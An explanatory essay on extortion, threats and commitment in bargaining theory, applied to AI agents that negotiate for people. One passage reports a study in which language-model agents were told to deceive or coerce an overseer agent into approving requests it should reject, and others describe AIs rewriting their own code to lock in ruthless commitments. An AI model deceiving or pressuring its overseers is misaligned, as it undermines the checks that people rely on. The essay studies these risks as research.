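# Can limited or emotionally driven reasoning make AI agents harder to extort?

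## How extortion works on an agent that calculates

Extortion means demanding a concession by threatening harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause. A kidnapper who asks for a ransom does this, and so does a gang that encrypts a hospital's files and offers to sell the key. Since the 1950s, economists and strategists have studied extortion as part of bargaining theory, alongside nuclear deterrence, because in both cases one party influences another's choice by threatening a harm that neither wants. The theory now also applies to AI agents, software systems that make decisions for a person or an organisation with little supervision. These agents increasingly deal with other agents, and anyone who deals with an agent can threaten it.

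Intelligence, wealth and skill in argument are "by no means universal advantages in bargaining situations", as the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), and they can make an agent worse off under extortion. An agent that weighs each threat on its merits gives in whenever that is less bad than the threatened harm, so anyone able to threaten enough harm can make it comply. The agent might be safer if it could not understand threats, if its builders gave it a fixed habit of refusing, or if it reacted as an angry person would. Each of these changes has to be judged separately on how many threats the agent attracts and how much it loses when someone threatens it anyway, because a change that reduces the number of threats can increase the loss from each one.

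### Threats, warnings and hard bargains

The threatener is the party that makes a threat, and the target is the party it demands something from. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make the target worse off unless it complies, and an offer as a proposal to make it better off if it does. Both definitions compare the target's position with some other situation, which philosophers call the baseline. The choice of baseline largely determines whether a proposal counts as extortion or commerce.

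The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to tell threats from offers in ordinary cases. A proposal has two conditional halves, and the test is to compare the half the recipient likes less with how things normally stand. A robber's proposal includes "if you keep your valuables, I will harm you". People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat. A travel salesman's proposal includes "if you do not pay, you get no holiday". People do not normally get free holidays, so he is making an offer. The wording alone does not show whether a proposal is a threat or an offer, because a robber and a pharmaceutical company can both propose "your money or your life".

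A hard bargain is a form of selling, not extortion. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were last week, but he has only made them a worse offer. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics handout, retells this example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to show that the normal course of events is an unstable baseline for telling threats from offers.

Warnings also differ from threats in whether the speaker would want to follow through. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) suggested that a warning gives true information about the speaker's incentives, while a threat announces an act that the speaker "would manifestly prefer not to do" when the time came. In his example, telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat, but telling him that you will call the police is a warning, because you would have every reason to call them if he stayed.

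Trade is the hardest of these to distinguish formally from extortion. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how agents with conflicting aims might threaten one another, points out that the two have the same payoff structure, in which the target complies, the threatener holds back, and both end up better off than if the threat had been carried out. The essay distinguishes them by comparison with a default, which it tentatively defines as what each party would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default, while extortion leaves the target worse off whether or not it complies.

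The definition of extortion at the start of this section uses a baseline of that kind, which is good enough for most cases. Robert Nozick showed a weakness in it in 1969 with an example that both encyclopedias repeat. A slave owner beats his slave every day, and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick thought that the slave's own preference between the two baselines should decide, which makes the proposal a threat. If an agent judges proposals against what usually happens, a threatener can make a threat pass as an offer by starting the harm first and then offering to stop. People also disagree in good faith about where the baseline lies, which is a problem for any agent that treats extortion differently from trade.

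### The game and its numbers

The simplest model of extortion has three steps:

1. The threatener decides whether to make a threat.
2. If there is a threat, the target gives in or refuses.
3. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or backs down.

The examples throughout use the same numbers. If the target gives in to the demand, it loses $d = 10$ and the threatener gains 10. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses $h = 30$ and the threatener loses $k = 5$. The threatener also loses $c = 1$ by making the threat, because it has to find the target, get the message across and take whatever risk that involves.

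| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target gives in | +9 | −10 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener carries it out | −6 | −30 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener backs down | −1 | 0 |

Backward induction solves such a game by working out what a sensible player would do at the last step, taking that as known at the step before, and continuing to the beginning. If nothing binds the threatener, it backs down at step three, because the target has already refused to give up the 10 and the threatener would lose another 5 by carrying out the threat. At step two, the target can foresee this and refuses, since it would lose 10 by giving in and nothing by refusing. At step one, the threatener can foresee the refusal and makes no threat, since it would expect to lose 1 by making one.

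So careful reasoning is a full defence against an uncommitted threatener. A less careful target, which looks at the 30 and pays, loses money to bluffs. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) wrote that threats have a built-in implausibility, because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off and is therefore irrational. The threatener's whole problem, he argued, is to make them plausible anyway.

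A threat can be plausible enough to work even if the target is not certain that it will be carried out. If the target thinks the threatener will carry out the threat with probability $p$, it loses $30p$ on average by refusing and 10 by giving in, so it gives in whenever $p$ is above one third. If the harm is 300 instead, it gives in whenever $p$ is above one in thirty. A target that does not know the threatener's incentives can therefore be vulnerable to bluffs, and it becomes more vulnerable as the threatened harm grows.

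### The threat that nobody wants to carry out

A threat is credible when the target has reason to believe that refusing will lead the threatener to carry it out. Schelling explained how such a threat can exist even when carrying it out helps no one. The threatener has no incentive to carry it out, before or after the target responds, but it does have an incentive to commit itself to doing so, because the threat, rather than its fulfilment, gets the threatener what it wants. If the threat works, the threatener loses nothing by having committed itself. Schelling drew the odd conclusion that the more certain the threatener is to carry out the threat after a refusal, the less likely it is to have to.

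A commitment here is anything that removes or penalises one's own later options so that others can rely on what one will do. Schelling's essay lists several ways for a threatener to commit itself. It can stake its reputation on following through, sign a contract with a third party under which it forfeits money if it relents, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who suffers none of the further harm. It can also pretend to want revenge, though Schelling thought this option was "most readily available to the truly revengeful". Ellsberg's list overlaps with Schelling's and adds the tactic of making the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener. These devices all move the decision at step three to before the target chooses. The threatener then leaves the target with what Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, called the "last clear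 chance" to avoid the damage. For example, a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop leaves the other driver with the last clear chance to avoid a crash, as long as the other driver can see that he cannot stop.

The binding has to be strong enough that the threatener would rather carry out the threat than back down. In the 1960 book, Schelling treats a commitment as a penalty that a player attaches to its own retreat, and he uses small payoff tables to show that a penalty below a certain size achieves nothing. In the example above, that size is 5. A threatener who would forfeit 4 by backing down still prefers that to spending 5 on the harm, and a target who knows both figures still refuses. If the forfeit is 6, the threatener prefers to carry out the harm. The target must then choose between losing 10 by paying and losing 30 by refusing, so it pays. Reasoning backwards, the threatener expects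 to clear 9 and makes the threat.

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had thought otherwise, and Schelling disagreed with them. Some people evidently still hold their view, since Slantchev (2014), in the university lecture *National Security Strategy*, sets out to disprove it. Schelling's example was a man who comes to the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets ten dollars. If $k$ is 50 in the numerical example, carrying out the threat hurts the threatener more than the target. A committed threatener still collects, because the target compares only the 10 it would lose by giving in with the 30 it would lose if the threat were carried out.

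Real commitments are rarely this firm. Once a target has refused, the threat has failed, and Schelling noted that both sides then have an interest in undoing the commitment if they can. A target that sees a loophole beforehand will take the threat less seriously. Schelling also thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves, only a collection of ambiguous and unreliable ones. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits these observations with changing the direction of game theory. Reinhard Selten remarked in 1964 that the cooperative models of the time assumed away the problem of commitment. He and John Harsanyi later helped build models in which the outcome depends on the order of moves and what each player knows at each move.

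### How much refusal is enough

The committed threatener is the problem that the rest of the argument has to deal with. Suppose that it meets a target who will refuse with probability $r$. If the target gives in, the threatener gains $d$. If the target refuses, it loses $k$, since it is bound to go ahead. Either way it has spent $c$. On average the threat brings in

$$(1 - r)\,d - r\,k - c$$

which is above zero only as long as $r$ is smaller than

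$$r^* = \frac{d - c}{d + k} = \frac{10 - 1}{10 + 5} = 0.6$$

The refusal threshold is the probability of refusal above which making a threat no longer benefits the extortionist. A target that refuses more than six times in ten is not worth threatening, even if it sometimes gives in.

The harm $h$ determines whether a calculating target gives in, but it does not appear in the formula, so the threatener gains nothing by making it larger than it needs to be. The threatener's own loss from carrying out the threat, $k$, does appear, so the comparison that Schelling dismissed still matters in a weaker form. He conceded that this loss starts to matter once there is some chance that a committed threat will go unheeded. With $k$ at 50, the threshold drops to 0.15, so the man on the porch should stay at home unless he is quite sure the householder will give in. With $k$ at zero, it rises to 0.9, so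 a threat that the threatener loses little by carrying out can be worth making even when refusal is likely.

A target that refuses too rarely to deter threats loses more than one that never refuses. While $r$ is below 0.6, the threats keep coming, and the target loses an average of $10(1 - r) + 30r = 10 + 20r$ on each. A target that refuses half the time receives as many threats as one that always complies, but loses 20 on each instead of 10. Just below the threshold, it loses almost 22. Above the threshold, the threats stop and the target loses nothing, provided that threateners know how often it refuses.

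The figure of 0.6 rests on assumptions that real cases break in various ways:

- The threatener is committed. A bluffer who is free to back down loses only $c$ when the target refuses, so bluffing pays until refusals reach $(d - c)/d$, or 0.9.
- The threatener knows $r$. Strictly, what enters the calculation is its estimate of $r$, so a target that always refuses but looks compliant will receive threats and lose 30 each time. Visibility, meaning how well a threatener can tell in advance how the target will respond, is a separate matter from the disposition itself.
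- The threatener cares about its average gain and nothing else. Spite would lower the effective value of $k$, and so would a reputation for ruthlessness that helps with later victims. Retaliation works the other way. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* shows, a counterthreat that the target is certain to use is equivalent to a higher cost of carrying out the threat. One that would cost the threatener a further 10 raises $k$ to 15 and lowers the threshold to 0.36.
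- The demand stays at 10. A threatener facing a target that always calculates could ask for 29 and get it, and at that price the threshold is about 0.82.

### Deciding once, or deciding each time

The target that pays 10 to avoid losing 30 is reasoning case by case. It takes the threat as given and picks the best response still available. Its arithmetic is correct, but it ignores that the threatener did the same arithmetic first and made the threat because the target would pay. In policy reasoning, the agent instead chooses in advance how it will respond to all threats of a kind, and considers how that choice affects whether anyone will make them.

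The two methods can lead to opposite choices from the same table. After a threat has arrived, the target loses 10 by giving in and 30 by refusing, so giving in is better. Before any threat has arrived, a target known to refuse can expect fewer threats than one known to give in, but it will lose 30 instead of 10 to each threat that comes anyway. Which policy is better depends on how many threats come anyway, and the table doesn't include that number.

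Timing matters as much for the target as for the threatener. Schelling wrote that the target should show obstinacy before the threatener commits, because disbelief does no good once a binding threat has arrived. If the target binds itself to refusing first, a threatener who commits anyway can only guarantee the outcome in the third row of the table, where the threatener loses 6 and the target loses 30. An intention to refuse doesn't bind the target if it would reconsider when faced with losing 30.

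Three proposed protections are meant to keep the agent from reconsidering in step two. Limited reflection means that the agent fails to receive, understand or think through a threat, either because it can't or because it was designed not to. A refusal disposition is a fixed tendency to reject extortionate demands, whatever the consequences in a particular case. An emotion-like commitment is a reaction, such as anger, that makes refusal attractive when the demand arrives. For an AI system, the term describes behaviour and does not imply feeling. The alternative to all three is an agent that reasons as fully as it can but settles its policy before any threat arrives.

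Most of this is hypothetical for humans, since people cannot choose their temperaments to suit their enemies. Someone who delegates decisions to an AI agent, however, can influence how it responds to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a person, Bob, who has delegated some of his decisions to such an agent. Alice announces that she will spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she has wasted her money and Bob is worse off too. The agent's response depends on its prompt, its training and the software around it, all of which Bob or the agent's developer can change before Alice makes her threat.

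There is some evidence that AI agents can already coerce one another, but the measured effect is small. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed language-model agents to get an overseer agent to approve requests it had grounds to reject. Telling the agents to coerce the overseer raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 31 for telling them to deceive it. Some of the increase from coercion may come from persistence, because the coercing agents could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs stopped at the overseer's first decision. When two agents negotiated a meeting time as equals, losses from talks that ended without a deal cancelled most of the gains from coercion.

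Delegation also affects the credibility of both sides. Schelling observed that a negotiator can gain by sending an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, so long as the other party can see that they are. An AI agent could be ideal for this role or poor at it, depending on whether outsiders can check what it will do. The proposal by Oesterheld and colleagues has a similar requirement, since it works only if Alice trusts that the agent has the dispositions Bob gave it. Threateners can also commit themselves through software, such as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that executes automatically once its conditions hold. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that giving one player a smart-contract move is equivalent to making that player the leader, who commits before the others respond. The reliable means of commitment that Schelling found missing in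 1956 may therefore become as available to threateners as to the agents trying to deter them.

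## Limited reflection: not grasping, hearing or weighing a threat

A threat can only influence a target that receives it, understands it and takes it seriously. In his 1956 essay, Schelling concluded that a target can deter threats by failing to do any one of these, and that real ignorance may work better than pretence because it is "more convincing to the prospective threatener". His examples are bank vaults, tariff talks and kidnappings. Most have a close equivalent in AI agent design, but these equivalents also block some things the agent needs.

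### Four ways to miss a threat

Some targets cannot understand the threat. Schelling wrote that the threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary "too unintelligent to comprehend it". Such a target never compares the 10 it would lose by paying with the 30 it would lose by refusing, so raising the 30 to 300 makes no difference. A target can also understand the words but fail to recognise the commitment behind them. Schelling imagined people who bind themselves by special ceremonies and noted that not knowing the other side's ceremonies can be an advantage. An AI agent that cannot read smart contracts could have the same advantage against a threatener who uses one to commit.

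A threat can also fail because it never reaches its target. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he has no way of contacting the family. Schelling suggested, as a "perhaps impractical" idea, a law that would confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. He thought that cutting off communication could deter a threat even if the target did it openly for that purpose. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an online essay on his later book, describes two people who must find each other to collect a prize. One deliberately breaks his radio so that it can transmit but not receive, announces where he is, and sits down. The other then has to climb for two days to reach him.

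Under a restricted agenda, by contrast, the target can hear a threat but has no authority to discuss it. In Schelling's example, two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one could get better terms by threatening a purely punitive change in some other tariff. If the other country's delegates aren't authorized even to take notice of other goods, that threat has to wait. In his numerical example, two projects cost 3 each, and each is worth 2 to party A and 4 to party B. If the parties discuss the projects separately, A has no reason to pay for either, while B gains by paying for both, so A gets 4 for nothing. If B can link the projects and credibly threaten to abandon both unless A pays for one, A pays 3 and gains only 1. Keeping the projects separate is therefore worth 3 to A.

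Some devices go further and take away the power to comply. A time lock on a bank vault does this, and so does a Yale rule, mentioned by Schelling, that stopped instructors from changing a grade once it was on record. An instructor may understand a student's threat perfectly and still be unable to change the grade.

Finally, a target may not believe the threat. In the running example, a target that always puts the chance of the harm below one in three never pays. Unlike a time lock, disbelief can be mistaken, in which case the target loses 30.

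### The threatener has to know in time

According to Schelling, such limitations protect a target only if the threatener knows about them before making a binding threat. If the target's ignorance "fails to persuade him and he commits himself to the threat, both sides lose". With the same numbers as before, a target that cannot respond loses nothing to each threatener who finds out in time and 30 to each one who does not. A calculating target would have paid 10 to each. If all of them would have threatened a calculating target, the limitation leaves the target better off only when more than two thirds find out in time.

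A target that has made itself unreachable also gives up a chance to limit the damage after a threat has failed. Undoing the threatener's commitment to carry out the threat usually takes some communication, such as finding a way to interpret the threat that lets the threatener back down without losing face.

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested the effect of visibility in a Copenhagen laboratory. Two players each demanded a share of 100 points. They got what they asked for if the demands totaled 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. Player A demanded first, and player B could choose beforehand not to see A's demand. In theory, A can demand almost everything if B looks, because B does best by taking what is left. If A knows that B will not look, this no longer works, and an even split is the obvious guess.

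| Average points earned by B | B does not look | B looks |
|---|---|---|
| A knows whether B will look | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| A does not know | 21.4 | 33.7 |

So not looking helped B when A knew about it and hurt B when A did not know. In the second case, A asked for about 60 on average while a B who had not looked asked for 49, and many of these pairs got nothing. Players chose whether to look, so some of the difference may come from who chose each option, but the theory does predict the reversal. B players needed practice to see the advantage. When A could see the choice, fewer than 40% of them avoided looking in the first round, but more than 85% did by the end of the 15 rounds. The experiment included demands but no threats of harm, so it tests whether visible ignorance helps in bargaining, and only indirectly whether it helps against extortion.

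Visibility can also favour the party that is worse at predicting. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers an AI system that predicts humans perfectly but is opaque to them. The humans can then make commitments that the AI can verify, but the AI cannot do the same, which gives the humans something like a first-mover advantage.

### The same limits in an AI agent

A builder can keep threats from reaching an AI agent by restricting its inputs. A purchasing agent might accept only a form with fields for item, quantity, price and delivery date. A supplier then can't tell it that he will leak its owner's customer list unless it doubles its order. But he also can't tell it that his factory has burned down, that a cheaper part would do the same job, or that somebody has broken into its account. He can still raise his price and email the threat to the agent's owner. Schelling's kidnapping law would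 have confined all the interested relatives, presumably to stop kidnappers from redirecting their threats in this way.

Narrow authority is the software version of the time lock. An agent that can pay only approved suppliers, up to a fixed limit, cannot hand over a database or send money to a stranger, no matter how well it understands the threat. But it also cannot make deals that require something outside its authority. Schelling describes two neighbours who would each give 8 hours a week to have a scout troop, but running one takes 10 hours and one person has to do it all. The troop is worth 16 hours to them together, yet neither will run it unless the other can pay in cash or do, say, 5 hours of gardening in return. An agent authorised to discuss only the scout troop could not make that deal. An agent with narrow authority can also still be extorted over anything within that authority,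 and a threatener who understood the arrangement would target whoever could widen it.

An agent that can't understand threats is harder to build, because one based on a language model can read a threat as easily as any other message. The practical version is to limit how much the agent reasons about the other party. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a "behaviorist genie", an AI designed not to model other minds in more detail than an approved set of models allows. The restriction is meant, among other things, to stop the AI from manipulating its programmers and from modelling distant hostile superintelligences. The hope is that such an AI could still be extremely good with physical objects and technology.

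Such a cap would block threats that work only if the target works out what the threatener has committed to. That includes threats nobody has sent, where an AI infers what some hostile agent would do to it and acts on the inference. But an agent that cannot model the other party also cannot tell a bluff from a binding threat, or work out what the other party would accept in a trade. An agent that instead disbelieved all statements about future conduct would also disbelieve promises, so it would miss every deal in which it had to perform first and trust the other side to follow.

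Narrow authority looks like the best of these designs, because it leaves the agent's understanding intact and limits only what it can give away.

### The falling boulder

A driver should swerve if a boulder is rolling towards her car, even though she can't bargain with it or change its path. An agent that ignores everything it cannot understand as an offer would be hit. If the agent loses 10 by swerving and 30 by being hit, as in the running example, ignoring everything is better than always swerving only if deliberate threats outnumber natural dangers by more than two to one and the threats stop once the agent ignores them.

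In a passage quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and AI risk, uses rocks to argue for the other side. He writes that a rational agent should do at least as well for itself as a rock, since behaving like a rock is simple and takes few resources. He makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. He says an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. Nobody can extort a rock, but a rock also loses nothing when something hits it, unlike an agent with 30 at stake. An agent that responds to trade and ignores threats also has to tell them apart, even though their payoffs can look the same.

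If agents swerve for boulders but refuse threats, a threatener gains by looking like a boulder. It can release a program that deletes the target's files when a timer runs out, with nobody reading the replies, or send a clerk who has no power to change the terms. A target that considers only the program or the clerk sees something whose behaviour is fixed, and the sensible response to that is to pay 10 to avoid losing 30.

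The usual answer is that the agent should swerve if the boulder came loose by itself, but refuse to if somebody pushed it because drivers swerve, since swerving will then bring more boulders. This rule seems right, but following it requires the agent to reason about other minds, which limited reflection was meant to avoid. The agent also needs evidence about who pushed the boulder, and a competent threatener will hide that evidence.

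Simplicity can give a threatener power even when the simplicity is genuine. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, studied repeated games between a fully rational player and one limited to strategies that a simple machine with finitely many internal states could carry out. They showed that the rational player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every such machine. In some games, the simple player can exploit this to "blackmail" the rational one. They also showed that this advantage disappears in repeated zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because the rational player can hold the machine down to the payoff it could guarantee itself against any opponent. Being simple helps only when both players want to avoid some outcome, as in extortion.

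### Committing before thinking

A target gains if it can settle on refusal before learning what the threatener has committed to, while a threatener gains if it can commit before learning that the target refuses. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what happens when both sides act on these incentives, choosing only by expected consequences and not caring whether somebody arranged their options maliciously. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they adapt to whatever threats others have already set up. The first of them to commit can largely control what the others do.

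"First" refers to the order in which agents learn things, which need not match clock time. Each agent gives way to the commitments it knows about when it chooses, so an agent that studies its opponents risks discovering a commitment it will have to give way to. Kokotajlo points out that this is a reason to commit early, while the agent still knows little and has not thought much. Adopting updateless decision theory, which chooses policies without regard to what the agent has since learned, would amount to making many such commitments at once.

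Learning about others' commitments can help an agent as well as weaken it. The knowledge is harmful when the other side committed because it expected the agent to find out. If the other side would have committed anyway, the knowledge can prevent a disaster. This fits the experiment by Poulsen and Roos, in which B did better by looking when A could not tell whether B had looked.

The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the driver choosing the row.

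| | Other driver swerves | Other driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| Drive on | +10, −10 | −100, −100 |

Suppose that either driver can throw out the steering wheel, and that the other takes two seconds to notice. Alice reasons that Bob will swerve once he sees that her wheel is gone, because losing 10 is better than losing 100. She throws it out after one second. Bob reasons the same way about Alice and throws out his own wheel a second later, before he notices that hers is gone. Either move would have won against a driver who waited to see what the other did, but because both drivers made it, they crash and each loses 100.

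With these payoffs, driving on blindly is better than swerving only if there is less than a one in ten chance that the other driver has committed to driving on. Two agents of the same design have little reason to expect a chance that low, since any argument that convinces one will probably convince the other.

Schelling described such a collision in 1956, with two people who bargain by letter and are bound as soon as they sign. If their letters cross in the post, they are stuck with incompatible demands. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, updates the example with two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Because verifying the other's demand takes time, both may lock in 60% before either finds out.

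Purely defensive commitments can conflict too. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AIs that each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet, and each finds the other's idea of a reasonable request intolerable, so they end up in all-out war.

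Kokotajlo was not certain this was a big problem, and he described his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held". One objection is that costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people. He replied that people are bad at making binding commitments, whereas an AI could make one by changing its code. He gave the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asked what would have happened if she could have made that threat binding.

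Whether it helps to commit first depends partly on the kind of commitment. Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, proved that going first never hurts in a two-player game if the players can make conditional commitments, which specify a response to each thing the other might do, such as "If you threaten me I will refuse, and otherwise I will trade." Going first with an unconditional commitment can hurt. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who commits to rock loses to paper. With three players, going first can hurt even when commitments are conditional. In one of the paper's three-player games, two of the players have identical preferences. They get 1 each if the one in the weaker position commits first, but 2 each if the other commits first and the weaker one commits last.

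The proof for two players assumes that commitments are unbreakable and that the players make them in a fixed order. It gives agents a reason to commit first, but it does not cover two agents that both believe they are first, a situation Harrenstein and colleagues mention separately. In another of their examples, each player would gain by convincing the other that it is committed, but both get nothing if both commit and neither is convinced.

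*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligent AI could resist this pressure through limited reflection, by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the weaker claim that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two demands from becoming a disaster. A more modest idea is for an agent to postpone studying particular opponents while it works out how to bargain in general. That gives it time to choose a sensible commitment, but it still has to make sure the commitment is compatible with other agents' commitments.

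### Delays and conditional commitments

The collision in Chicken happens because each driver's commitment binds before the other driver learns of it. A delay before commitments bind would help. Suppose both drivers register their commitments with a service they trust, such as a blockchain, and every commitment stays tentative for one minute. Alice registers "I drive on" after one second, and Bob does the same after two. The registered times are public, so both soon know that Alice was first. Before the minute is up, each driver has to confirm or withdraw, and only the driver who registered later may make this decision depend on the other's. Bob submits "if Alice confirms, I withdraw", and Alice confirms. She drives on and he swerves, so he loses 10 instead of 100.

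The decisions have to stay secret until the deadline. If Alice could prove early that she had confirmed, the drivers would race to confirm. So each driver submits a cryptographic fingerprint, a code that fixes the decision without revealing it, and reveals the decision afterwards. The delay also gives them time to notice a better arrangement, such as both stopping and Bob paying Alice a small sum.

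The rule about who may respond to whom is needed because conditional commitments can contradict each other. In an example from Harrenstein and colleagues that also applies to the two drivers, Alice commits to doing whatever Bob does, and Bob commits to doing the opposite of whatever Alice does. They cannot both keep their commitments. Letting only the later party respond to the earlier one prevents this contradiction.

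A delay protocol works only if agents can't easily make binding commitments outside it, and an agent that is already good at making ruthless commitments has little reason to join. Bob could also confirm anyway, to build a reputation for never giving way. The protocol also favours whoever registers first, which is a problem when dealing with extortion. A target is in the stronger position if it registers its refusal before the threat arrives, but is under pressure to give in if it registers afterwards. That pressure would reduce the damage from collisions, but it could also make threats more attractive to anyone quick enough to register first.

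DiGiovanni's agenda focuses on conditional commitments that try to avoid this kind of favouritism. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. It can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the agents to agree on what is fair. Agents may still fail to adopt one, and DiGiovanni warns that AIs, or the people supervising them, might lock in incompatible commitments first. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the group has begun evaluating AI models' willingness to make commitments.

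## Fixed refusal, and the threat that comes anyway

An agent with a refusal disposition understands and believes a threat but still refuses. A committed threatener loses 6 and gains nothing against such an agent, so it makes no threat if it can see the disposition beforehand and wants only the concession. The agent can still trade and swerve to avoid a falling boulder, because its understanding is intact, but it has to be able to recognise extortion.

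The disposition to refuse doesn't make a threat any less harmful if someone makes it anyway. The threatener may have made a mistake, not known about the disposition, committed to the threat before learning of it, or simply wanted to do the harm.

### How rare stray threats have to be

Suppose that a target that always pays would receive 100 threats over some period. It would lose 10 to each, or 1,000 in all. A target that always refuses loses 30 to each threat that still arrives, so it loses 600 if 20 arrive and 1,200 if 40 do. If $s$ is the share of the threats that refusal fails to deter, refusing is better than paying when

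$$s\,h < d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s < \frac{d}{h} = \frac{10}{30} = \frac{1}{3}$$

This is the same bound as for a target that can't respond. It becomes much harder to meet as the harm grows while the demand stays at 10.

| Harm if the threatener carries out the threat | Largest tolerable share of stray threats |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 3 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 30 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 300 |

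A fixed refuser can tolerate more stray threats if some are bluffs or if paying would lead to higher demands. If half of the stray threats are bluffs, the target loses only 15 to each on average, and it can tolerate two in three threats coming anyway. Demands may also rise once threateners learn that a target always pays. At a demand of 29, refusing is better than paying unless almost every threat comes anyway. Fixed refusal is therefore riskiest when someone threatens enormous harm to back a small demand.

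The calculation also assumes that the target can average its losses over many threats. If the harm would destroy the target, the target may not survive to benefit from deterring later threats. If refusing provokes threats that a paying target would never have received, those threats also count towards $s$.

### The bomb and the coconut

Even if the disposition to ignore threats is a good bet, it can lead the agent to do something that looks absurd. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit imagines two people on a desert island, each of whom can see the other's dispositions. One has a bomb and has become a "threat-fulfiller", who carries out his threats however bad the result is for him. He plans to make the other his slave by regularly threatening to set off the bomb. She can stay free only by becoming a "threat-ignorer", and she does. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens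 to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If she acts on her disposition, they both die. Parfit calls this case Your Fatal Threat.

Parfit agrees that she had good reason to become a threat-ignorer. He denies that this makes it rational to ignore this particular threat, when she knows that ignoring it will kill her and that complying would mean giving up a coconut.

His opponent was David Gauthier, a philosopher who wanted to show that keeping an agreement can be rational even when breaking it would pay. He argued that if someone acquired a disposition because she reasonably expected it to improve her life, it was rational for her to act on it. At first he accepted what this implied about the coconut, writing "We are unmoved".

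He later weakened his view, holding that acting on a disposition is rational only while the person still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. The fatal threat removes that reason, so she may hand over the coconut. Parfit responded by changing the story so that she would have died some time ago if she had not become a threat-ignorer. Acquiring the disposition then did make her life go better, so the revised view again implies that she should die rather than hand over a coconut. To answer anyone who thinks death is better than slavery, Parfit added that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so giving in once would leave her alive and soon free.

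Gauthier could narrow his position further and ask only whether having the disposition is good for her now. Parfit thought this would handle the coconut example but leave Gauthier without his defence of promises, because someone who could break a promise secretly and swiftly would also be better off, at that moment, without a disposition to keep it.

Parfit's other example, Schelling's Case, uses a temporary disposition. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can see that threats are now pointless and that the man is in no state to call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them and beats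 his children because he loves them.

Gauthier held that these acts were rational, partly because they helped convince the robber. Parfit ruled out that reason by supposing that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows what it does. The burning and beating then achieve nothing, although they still come from an advantageous disposition. Parfit concluded that a disposition can be rational to acquire but irrational to act on.

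In a dispute with the philosopher David Lewis about nuclear retaliation, Gauthier also argued that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit answered that the policy requires only the disposition, and that the acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". This seems right for the threat-ignorer, since refusing the last threat does nothing to deter it.

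Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, also withdrew his earlier defence of carrying out a deterrent threat after it has failed. He now argued that it is rational to honour a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. A farmer who promises to help with his neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own passes this test, because even after keeping his word he is better off than if he had harvested alone. A farmer who threatens to let a shared lane decay unless his neighbour helps maintain it fails the test, because if the neighbour ignores him, carrying out the threat leaves him without a usable lane and worse off than if he had never made it.

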